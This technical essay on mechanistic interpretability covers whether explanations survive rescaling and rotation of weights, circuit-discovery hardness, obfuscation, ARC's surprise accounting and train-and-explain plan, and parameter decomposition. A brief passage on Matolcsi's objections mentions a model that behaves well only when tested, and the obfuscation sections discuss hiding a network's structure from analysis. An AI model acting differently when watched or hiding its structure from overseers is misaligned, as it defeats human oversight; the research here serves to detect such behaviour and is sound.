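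For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. If such results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But the test needs a circuit to make the variants, and a network can have many valid circuits, so the result might depend on which one the researcher uses.

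Sun and Toneva speak of "interpretations" instead of "algorithms" because they hold that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that definitions of equivalence have pathological consequences without one. All perfect solutions to a task are the same if we describe networks only by their inputs and outputs, but even two exact rewrites of one network are different if we describe every weight. The clock and the pizza also become the same method if we describe them only as "put the numbers on circles and find the angle of the sum".

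### Are they like several proofs of one theorem?

A theorem can have several correct proofs, and mathematicians don't consider this a defect. Méloux and colleagues make a similar comparison with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different basic quantities but predict the same motions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network only has to help us predict or control it, so it does no harm if other explanations do too.

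The comparison with proofs works well for the two XOR formulas that differ only in which activations count as 1, since each translates into the other and no experiment on the network could support one over the other. It works less well for explanations that assign the same step to different units. A proof only has to show that a theorem is true, not how anyone thought of it, but an explanation of a network usually includes claims about which parts carry out which steps, and those claims can conflict.

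If two conflicting explanations both pass a test, the test may be too weak. Another experiment, such as removing a unit or trying new inputs, could distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it involves one more unit. They suggest also requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria.

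Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. The supposed carry variable in Llama can be used to change an answer from 91 to 81, but if it is deleted to stop the model from carrying, the model still gets 98.8% of its sums right.

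## Can rewriting a network make its explanation infeasible to find?

A short explanation can exist and still be hard to find. For example, 8,051 has exactly four divisors because it is the product of the primes 83 and 97. Checking that product takes one multiplication, but finding the factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication is still quick, but no publicly known method finds the factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Rewriting a network could similarly preserve a simple explanation but make finding it take a very large amount of computation.

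### How much the description language matters

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin flips is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results.

This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose an interpreter for language B, written in language A, is c bits long. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for a string x gives an A program for the same string, so

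K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

The same argument works in the other direction, with an interpreter for A written in B. Switching languages therefore changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant that is the same for every string, a result known as the invariance theorem.

Changing a fixed convention, such as writing bits as +1/−1 instead of 0/1, adds at most the length of a conversion program to the shortest program for a network. A random rotation can add much more if the program has to print the exact weights. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a rotation has about 8.4 million free numbers, and the program has to contain them or a way to generate them. But if the program only has to compute the network's function, no exact rewrite can change the shortest length, because the original and rewritten networks compute the same function.

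So a short description still exists after any rewriting, but this is of little practical use because the constant c can be larger than everything we want to measure. The smallest network discussed below has ten parameters, or 320 bits at 32 bits each, and an interpreter of 1,000 bits would be about three times as long.

The theorem also doesn't take running time into account. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without any training data. A short program could print its weights, given the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed, but only by repeating the whole training run. The essay suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. There is also no algorithm that can find the shortest program for every string.

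Another problem is that a random string has the highest possible complexity, even though there is nothing to understand about it except that it is random. Sophistication, a related measure, counts only the string's structure. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set containing the string, where the set is small enough that the bits needed to pick out the string look random.

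### Scoring an explanation in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score that people can actually calculate:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts, in bits, how often the explanation "worked out" for no apparent reason. The second part measures how unlikely the behavior still is once we know the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation.

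ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight input bits. Its top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven AND or OR gates that uses all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines them. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
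| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also how the AND and OR gates match up | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is one bit per output. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the final OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per output.

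The next pattern is in the NOT gates. In the first layer, each input has a NOT gate in exactly one of the two halves. In later layers, both halves have NOT gates in the same places. Checking the 15 places takes 15 bits. If we treat the AND and OR gates as random, the two halves now have a correlation of −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which barely improves the total.

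The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half has an OR gate opposite it in the other. The negation of "a and b" is "not a or not b", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true. Describing this pattern takes seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and no surprise remains. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

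Some rewritings would hide this pattern without making the explanation worse. If someone swapped the two inputs of several gates in the bottom half, the gates would no longer line up. Sorting every gate's inputs by the lowest-numbered variable beneath each input would line them up again. The sorting rule is the same for every circuit, so by ARC's reasoning it should add no surprise.

However, the score doesn't include the time spent searching for a pattern. In a much larger circuit, an excellent explanation could score very few bits and still be infeasible to find.

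### How hard it is to find a circuit

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently. Most computer scientists expect that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to circuits in MLPs. They proved that many natural problems are NP-hard or harder, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes only one run, but the number of possible circuits doubles with every additional unit. Many of the problems stay hard even when features such as the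 network's depth are limited, and approximate solutions are often hard to find too.

More modest questions are tractable. Finding neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another is efficient because it only requires running the network on both sets. One can also efficiently find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a working circuit with at least one part whose removal would break it. If the network's parts are added one at a time, in any order, the circuit fails at first and works by the end, so at some point adding a single part must make it work. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million parts, but the resulting circuit may be almost the whole network.

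Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much stronger "minimal" can be. Their example has six parts that compute

x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2, x2 ⊕ x2

where ⊕ is XOR. The network's output is the XOR of all six, which simplifies to x2.

- **Quasi-minimal:** the first five parts work, and removing the first one breaks the circuit.
- **Locally minimal:** with the first three parts, removing any single part breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x1 does not.
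- **Subset-minimal:** the second and fourth parts give x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, and no smaller selection from these two works.
- **Smallest:** the first part alone is enough.

A simple search that removes parts one at a time can get stuck at a circuit that is only locally minimal. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they identify tests for which this condition holds.

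They also measured how long it takes to prove that a circuit matches the network throughout a region around the given inputs, instead of checking a few samples. In a small network for photographs, finding a circuit by sampling took 0.23 seconds, but only 46.5% of these circuits matched the network throughout the region. The provable method took almost 50 minutes per circuit, and its circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components compared with 16 for sampling.

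#### The same function as a table, a circuit or a tree

The way a function is written can affect whether a question about it is easy to answer. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies when an input can be deleted without changing any of a system's decisions. Suppose a delivery form has an address field and a "signature required" box. Two orders that differ only in the box must be handled differently, so this pair proves that the box has to stay. To prove that an input can be deleted, one has to show that no such pair exists for it.

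| How the function is written | Confirming that one input can go |
|---|---|
| Full table | Quick for the size of the table, but n bits need 2ⁿ rows |
| Compact circuit | No efficient method for all circuits, unless P = NP |
| Decision tree | Quick, by comparing the tree's leaves |

In a decision tree, each leaf covers a box of possible inputs and gives one decision. Two leaves with different decisions show that an input variable is needed if their boxes overlap on all the other variables. Simas used this to check a digit classifier whose images have 16 blocks with four possible values each, without going through all 4.3 billion images. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every decision on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all possible images. Someone given the same classifier as an arbitrary circuit would not have the structure that made this check quick.

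#### What hardness in the worst case means

If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can solve an NP-hard problem for every network, but the networks that make the problem hard may be very different from trained ones. Proofs of NP-hardness typically translate logical puzzles into networks, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. Arora and colleagues used an approximate method to find good circuits of about 200 neurons in a language model, but there is no guarantee that the problem is easy for trained networks in general.

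A problem can also be hard because the answer must take a particular form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows this for learning from examples. For some logical formulas, it is hard to find a formula of the same type that fits the data, but an efficient learner can succeed with another kind of predictor. For certain simple networks of threshold units, however, cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient learner can succeed with any kind of predictor. The results on the smallest circuit concern one form of explanation, so they leave open whether another form would be easier to find.

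### Obfuscation

Cryptographers have looked for ways to turn an understandable program into one that is hard to understand, which they call obfuscation. NP-hardness doesn't provide a way to do this. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that people could run it but learn nothing from the code beyond the outputs. A 2001 result showed that this is impossible in general, as Vitalik Buterin recounts in *Obfuscation* (2026). Having a program's code always lets people do something they couldn't do with the outputs alone, such as run the program on its own code.

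The weaker goal is indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient observer should be able to tell which one it was.

Suppose N is a network with a readable structure and M is a program of the same size that computes the same function in a completely different way. Any efficient analysis must give practically the same results for obfuscated N as for obfuscated M, because a difference would reveal which program was the original. An efficient analysis of obfuscated N therefore can't recover any feature that distinguishes N from M.

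The previous section gave two formulas for XOR, "(not both) and (at least one)" and "not (both or neither)". If we pad them to the same size and obfuscate one, nobody can efficiently find out which one we used. Someone could still try all four input combinations, see that the program computes XOR, and write a new formula. A network with thousands of input variables has too many combinations to try.

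Obfuscation does not hide all structure. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) notes that the best possible obfuscation reveals no more than any equivalent program does. A pattern that is easy to find in every equivalent program of similar size therefore remains easy to find after obfuscation.

*Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a simple, known way to build a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator: go through all circuits of the original size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of the same size all lead to the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which of them was the original. It is a standard form for the function and might even be quite readable. But this search takes far too long, and the difficult part of obfuscation is hiding the original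 efficiently.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to obfuscate programs efficiently, in the theoretical sense, under assumptions that cryptographers consider plausible. In practice, the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). A newer method is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. So obfuscation shows that equivalent networks with unrecoverable structure can exist, but nobody can currently turn a language model into one this way.

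#### Why rotations and rescalings are different

The rewritings in the earlier sections are much easier to undo. Rescaling by 10 turned 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) into 0.2·ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10). Dividing the unit's incoming weights and bias by the size of its first weight, and multiplying the outgoing weight by the same number, restores the original. The same rule works for any positive rescaling, as long as the first weight isn't zero. It takes one pass through the network.

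Rotating the residual stream doesn't hide the neurons or the connections between them, and one can often recover the original axes from the data.

Attackers have undone some simple transformations meant to protect models. A company might use such a transformation to run a model on someone else's computers without revealing users' text. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) reports that attackers reversed secret reorderings of hidden states with near-perfect accuracy. Other attackers recovered a model's entire vocabulary after a secret linear map had disguised its token vectors.

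### Building the explanation during training

Anyone who watches someone multiply 83 by 97 knows the factors of 8,051 without having to search for them. ARC hopes to get around obfuscation in a similar way. The Alignment Research Center accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them, and proposes to record structure as training adds it to the network. (Its essay describes obfuscation as hiding everything except input-output behavior, which is the ideal version that the 2001 result rules out, but the weaker version is enough for the argument.)

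The goal is the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states it for networks with two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of the parameters an explanation π, not much longer than the list of parameters, such that for any tolerance ε:

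1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. G's squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is the error that 1/ε² random samples would give.
3. G is mechanistic.

The context stops π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one average to estimate. π is too short to list an answer for every possible context, so it has to describe something that helps with most contexts.

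In this form, the principle only requires that π exist. The "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed into the network's parameters, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation. E's running time can be at most a constant multiple of T's. Since E has the seed, it can follow every step of training. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining the network takes twice as long as training alone, which ARC would consider a small increase if it avoided a catastrophe.

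Watching a network being trained can reveal facts about it that are hard to prove from its weights. Suppose T tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. E can see this selection and report it, but the report may not contain a short proof, so G has to trust it.

#### Is there enough time to find an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives an early argument for optimism about finding explanations. If an explanation has no more parameters than the network, searching for it should take no longer than searching for the network. When training improves the network through small random changes, the argument also requires that each change to the network need only a small change to the explanation.

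The essay also gives a counterexample to the assumption about size. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. About 200 bits are enough to describe the rules, but explaining a correlation between distant cells may require describing a pattern of 250 cells that travels across the grid, which can take more bits than describing the whole game. However, such patterns can only cause a noticeable correlation if they often appear by chance. A search that simulates random cells would then find them about as fast as they appear in the game.

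This rescues the conjecture in one case. The essay says there is neither a strong argument that the conjecture holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. ARC's 2026 essay says that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

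#### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because the plan no longer seemed viable. Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of success at about zero, while the people working on it usually said 10–20%.

One objection is that some behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear in that order in its training data, for reasons that lie in American history. An explanation of the model has to include such regularities as assumptions. But if it could also include the assumption that "the model behaves well whenever we test it", it would not reveal the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect. Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which regularities an explanation may assume.

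Another concern is where the search for explanations spends its effort. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A good explanation of both facts would involve gravity. If the search rewards such connections, it could spend any amount of time on discoveries the model never made, and run out of budget before reaching the important parts.

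Matolcsi also points to behavior that depends on things outside the network. A model might solve a problem with a Python interpreter, a web search or help from people, and its weights alone can't explain why these work. Since E has to track training from the beginning, the method wouldn't apply to a model that a company trained years earlier and keeps adapting.

In 2026, a researcher at ARC replied that the plan had become more concrete. ARC no longer treats any purely computational fact as unexplainable, so it can't excuse a failure to explain one by calling it a brute fact. For example, it should be possible to derive from a chess model's weights how much losing the queen reduces its chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing the games.

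Only facts about the outside world would remain as assumptions, and ARC wants these to be simple. An example is "Obama follows Barack", which takes up very few of a model's parameters. A method that prefers simple facts wouldn't assume that "the model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself. The method would learn facts about tools, such as that a calculator gives correct answers, much as the model learns them.

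The reply about effort is that π should describe the network as a whole and no longer has to explain a chosen list of behaviors. The estimator can work out unimportant details by running for longer, though a very specific question may need additional advice. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the outside world to learn.

These replies explain how the plan would address the first two objections, but they also make the plan more ambitious, as the ARC researcher acknowledges. Difficulties that used to arise when applying the theory now arise earlier, when explaining networks whose tasks are purely computational. This stage is easier to test because such networks can be very small.

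### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers x₀, x₁ and so on one at a time. After each number, they update their hidden units h by

h ← ReLU(Ah + wx)

and at the end they multiply h by an output matrix to get a score for each position.

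The smallest network that ARC explains has two hidden units and ten parameters, and takes a list of two numbers as input. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists. ARC's explanation begins by normalizing the weights, rescaling the hidden units so that each input weight in w is +1 or −1. This doesn't change the function the network computes.

A network that ARC built by hand shows why this helps. It has w = (1, −1), and its other matrices are

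| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | −1 | 1 |
| To unit 2 | 1 | −1 |
| To the score for x₀ | 1 | −1 |
| To the score for x₁ | −1 | 1 |

After the first number, the hidden units are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). Since ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) = x₀, they become ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second. The scores are then x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. If we rescale the first unit by 10, the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 becomes 10 and the connection from unit 1 to unit 2 becomes 0.1. The network still works perfectly, but the pattern of ones disappears until someone normalizes the weights again.

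The trained network only approximates this pattern. ARC scores its explanation as follows:

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the weights | 0 |
| Checking the signs of 10 parameters and whether 4 of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Comparing the effects of the two numbers in 4 regions of inputs | 4 |
| Finding these effects almost exactly equal in 2 other regions | about 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

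Normalizing adds no bits to the explanation because the procedure doesn't depend on the parameters. It is also necessary for the second step, because rescaling can make a connection between two different units larger or smaller than 1. Without a standard scale, this check would partly measure an arbitrary choice of scale. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find the network, and therefore considers the network fully understood.

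This method amounts to checking every region of inputs in which the network is linear, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The resulting accuracy estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network, but is less sure.

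ARC did not succeed with the 432-parameter network, which has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC again began by rescaling the units and then found a few with clear roles. Two of them together track the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers are negative. Three others help calculate the largest number with one position left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum.

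Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, and ARC could not work out what they do. ARC used the idea of leaving out one number to build a network by hand. This network has 22 hidden units and is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the handmade one. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can estimate it.

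Nobody obfuscated this network, ARC had already removed the arbitrary scale of its units, and reordering the units wouldn't reduce the number of connections. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from what the network learned rather than from arbitrary choices in how its weights are written. A larger network with exactly the same outputs might still be easier to understand, but the larger one ARC built by hand isn't an example because its outputs differ.

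## How can an explanation be made independent of conventions, and how can this be checked?

One way to keep conventions out of an explanation is to convert the network to a standard form first. ARC began its explanation of a ten-parameter network by rescaling the hidden units until every input weight was +1 or −1. A rescaled copy of that network would end up with the same parameters, so the arbitrary scale can't affect anything that follows. Another way is to use methods whose results don't depend on the convention. Researchers who can do neither can still state which changes shouldn't affect an explanation, then make those changes and check whether they do.

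### Standard forms

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, can rewrite a model's weights while loading it. Most of the rewriting concerns LayerNorm, which centers and normalizes the residual stream, multiplies each coordinate by its gain and adds a learned bias. Write n for the normalized vector, g for the gains and c for the biases. The next layer then computes

W(g ⊙ n + c) + b = (W·diag(g))n + (b + Wc)

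where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The library stores W·diag(g) and b + Wc as the new weights and bias, and drops g and c. A gain of 2 followed by a weight of 3 becomes a weight of 6, and so does a gain of 6 followed by a weight of 1. According to the library's explanatory notes, *further comments*, it never makes sense to think of the gains and the weights as separate objects.

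LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the residual stream before each layer reads it, so adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect on later layers. The library therefore centers the weights that write to the stream. A layer that used to add (5, 1, 3) now adds (2, −2, 0). Centering could change the output of a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

Some attention heads add a bias to their values. A head's attention weights sum to one, so this bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends, and the library moves it into the layer's output bias.

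The last step centers the output matrix by subtracting the average readout vector from every readout vector. All scores then shift by the same amount, and softmax returns the same probabilities. The library's reference page, *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, explains that components that merely add something to every score are then less likely to mislead people. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words and two heads contribute to their scores:

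| | "cat" | "dog" | "cat", centered | "dog", centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The model prefers "dog". Head A favors "cat", even though it contributes 4 of the 5 points for "dog" in the original scores and so looks like the main reason for the model's preference. Centering the scores makes head A's preference clear, as does taking the "dog" score minus the "cat" score. Head A contributes −1 to that difference and head B contributes 2, whether or not the scores are centered.

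The standard form leaves many conventions open. Removing the gains makes the residual stream easier to rotate, and the procedure doesn't select its axes. The order of the neurons is still arbitrary, as are the scale and basis of each head's queries and keys. The library's `granular_weight_processing` module, which tests each processing step separately and in combination, has another option for refactoring the attention matrices.

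The singular value decomposition gives one possible standard form for queries and keys. It writes WqᵀWk as USVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and S is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Setting Wq = S^(1/2)Uᵀ and Wk = S^(1/2)Vᵀ fixes everything but signs, as long as the multipliers are positive and all different. This generally doesn't work with rotary position encodings, because they allow far fewer changes of basis. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses a simpler form that does work with them, rescaling each head so that its query and key matrices have the same size, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. For example, sizes of 3 and 12 both become 6.

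Any standard form is a choice. At x = 1, the unit 12·ReLU(3x) has an activation of 6 if we balance its two weights, but an activation of 1 if we set its incoming weight to 1. People who agree on a form will get the same activations from equivalent networks, but a statement like "the activation is above 5" is meaningful only if we name the form.

### The Interaction Basis

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) looks for coordinates that don't depend on the starting coordinates. It argues that some of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and make the rest harder to see.

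Changing a layer's weights W by a small amount ΔW changes the network's outputs by about JΔWf, where f is the vector of activations that W multiplies and J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the product Wf. JΔWf is zero if ΔW acts only on directions in which f is always zero, or if it changes Wf only in directions that J maps to zero, so both kinds of direction are superfluous.

To find them, Bushnaq and colleagues average over a dataset. They treat the activations and the slopes as independent, and also treat different layers as independent, which are presumptions of the kind that Christiano and colleagues study. Two matrices then describe the layer:

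G = average of f·fᵀ

M = average of DᵀD

where D contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to f. G shows how strongly the activations use each direction, and M shows how strongly each direction affects the output. The Interaction Basis makes both matrices diagonal in three steps:

1. Change coordinates so that G becomes the identity matrix, dropping directions in which G is zero.
2. Rotate the result so that M becomes diagonal. G stays the identity, because a rotation doesn't change it.
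3. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its entry in M, dropping those with an entry of zero.

Suppose someone starts from Rf instead of f, where R is an invertible matrix. The first step makes G the identity in both versions, so the two sets of coordinates can differ only by a rotation. The second step uses the eigenvectors of M as axes, and these rotate with the coordinates. The final coordinates therefore agree up to sign, unless M has two equal diagonal entries after the second step. In that case, any pair of perpendicular axes in the corresponding plane works equally well.

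We can try this on the linear map from an earlier section, which sends (x, y) to (3x + y, x + 3y). If x and y are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, G is the identity. M has 10 on its diagonal and 6 elsewhere, so its eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 16 and 4. The Interaction Basis consists of 4(x + y)/√2 and 2(x − y)/√2. If we replace x by x′ = 10x and adjust the map to compensate, the first step divides x′ by 10 again and the result is the same. But in principal component analysis (PCA), the first principal component would now be x′, with 99% of the variance.

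The multipliers 4 and 2 were arbitrary when we could stretch the inputs freely. Here the data determine the amount of stretching, so the multipliers describe the map together with its inputs and could change with a different dataset.

#### Results on real networks

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that uses slopes with respect to the next layer instead of the final output, and compared it with PCA on three kinds of networks.

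In tests on five small image classifiers, the new basis needed fewer connections between coordinates of neighboring layers than PCA did to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. This held in every layer, and in one network, 25 connections between each pair of neighboring layers were enough. The basis also isolated a single direction that distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the full model. Setting the value along this direction to its average for the correct category (animal or vehicle) raised accuracy across all ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because the correction uses the right answer, but the result confirms that the later layers use this direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

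The results for transformers trained on modular addition were mixed. Across five networks, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant directions with PCA and only 3 with the new basis. But the new basis did not consistently separate the frequencies these networks use better than PCA did, and it needed fewer connections across the MLP layer in only three of the five networks.

On GPT-2 small, the method removed an arbitrary choice of coordinates but largely failed to find interpretable ones. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others that Bushnaq and colleagues examined were hard to interpret, much like those from PCA. They concluded that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

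One possible reason is that a single basis has to work for everything that reads from a layer. One circuit might respond to the color red and another to fire engines, and their directions need not fit into a common basis. Like ICA, the method also finds at most as many directions as the layer has coordinates.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing a basis for the activations by splitting the weights into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach for small networks, with components that sum to the original weights. It notes that components could meet this condition and still be completely unrelated to how the network works. The method therefore also requires that a few components reproduce the output on any given input.

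In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a language model with 67 million parameters. They express each weight matrix as a sum of components UVᵀ plus a small remainder. Each component measures the activations along the direction V and outputs the result along the direction U. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns.

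A separate network gives each component an importance between 0 and 1 for every token. If a component's importance is 0.3, scaling it to anywhere from 30% to 100% of its original size shouldn't change the model's output, even when the other components are scaled within their own ranges. Training tests this with random scalings and with scalings chosen to change the output as much as possible. For example, if one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, both have to count as important, because deleting only one changes the score even though deleting both doesn't. Training also rewards low importances and components that are important on few tokens.

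The final decomposition had about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. Keeping only those with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss it had after 12% of its training. The guarantee against harmful settings is limited. After 20 steps of searching for the worst setting, the model's outputs differed moderately from the original ones, and after 160 steps the two had little in common. The method reached a lower loss than transcoders (networks trained to imitate MLP layers with a few active features) for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

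#### Does this remove the dependence on scale and basis?

Splitting the weights into components removes part of an explanation's dependence on conventions. Suppose an exact rewrite of the network, such as a rotation of the residual stream, replaces W by BWA⁻¹. If we replace each component UVᵀ by BUVᵀA⁻¹, the new components add up to the new matrix, and weakening any of them has the same effect on the output as before. Every decomposition therefore has an equally good counterpart in the rewritten network, with the same importances.

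However, the training objective doesn't always have the same value for these counterparts. It includes a penalty on the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components, which rescaling can change even though rotation can't. Suppose a query weight is 1 and the components add up to 0.9, for a squared error of 0.01. Multiplying the head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 raises this error to 1 and reduces the squared error from a mismatch in the keys to a hundredth of what it was. Training could then produce different components for the two models, even though they compute the same function. One measure of how active a component is, the length of U times the inner product of V and the activations, also grows tenfold for this head's queries.

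The earlier method had a similar weakness. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), it kept components simple by penalizing norms that depend on the singular values of their weight matrices. Rescaling a matrix changes its singular values, although rotating it does not. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights, but gradients with respect to the weights also depend on scale.

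One could easily measure how much this matters in practice by rescaling each head, training a new decomposition, and checking whether its components match the old ones as well as components trained with only a new random seed do.

### Gauge symmetries

In physics, a gauge symmetry is a change in how a system is described that changes nothing observable. Several groups now use the term for changes to a transformer's weights that do not change the function it computes. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete list of these changes for standard transformers, including those with rotary encodings. In Wang and Wang's tests, the changes preserved outputs to machine precision. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) uses the corresponding list for attention layers to design networks that take other networks' weights as input.

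Such lists show which quantities a method can safely use. For an attention head without biases, these are the products WqᵀWk and WoWv. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that if the queries and keys have biases, the biases must change along with the matrices. It adds that the attention scores do not depend on the basis, although the query and key vectors do. So whether two equivalent models "have the same representation" depends on where in the computation we compare them.

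*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) proposes formulating the whole transformer, including its training, in terms of quantities that don't depend on the basis. Other researchers have proposed changing the architecture to remove the symmetry. Either approach would remove the ambiguity, but only for models built that way.

An invariant method may also be unable to answer the original question. Kim constructs a score for low-rank adapters, which are small additions BA to a weight matrix, trained to specialize a model. The score measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the product BA that preserve its rank, and it stays the same under any change of basis between B and A. But it can't rate the importance of the adapter's individual components, because the product alone doesn't determine what they are. Someone who wants to delete the least important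 component must first choose a basis.

### Stating which changes an explanation should survive

#### Interpretability as a set of symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that definitions of interpretability are too vague to test. They propose four requirements:

- **Inference equivariance.** Translating an input into the user's terms and applying the user's mental model gives the same answer as running the network and translating its output.
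- **Information invariance.** The model keeps only the information about the input that matters for the output.
- **Concept-closure invariance.** The translation preserves concepts, so that a word and its translation apply to the same objects.
- **Structural invariance.** The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

The first requirement generalizes the recoding of inputs. Suppose a network computes AND with bits written as +1 and −1, and a user thinks in terms of 0 and 1. The user understands the network in this sense if translating the bits into zeros and ones and applying AND always gives the network's answer.

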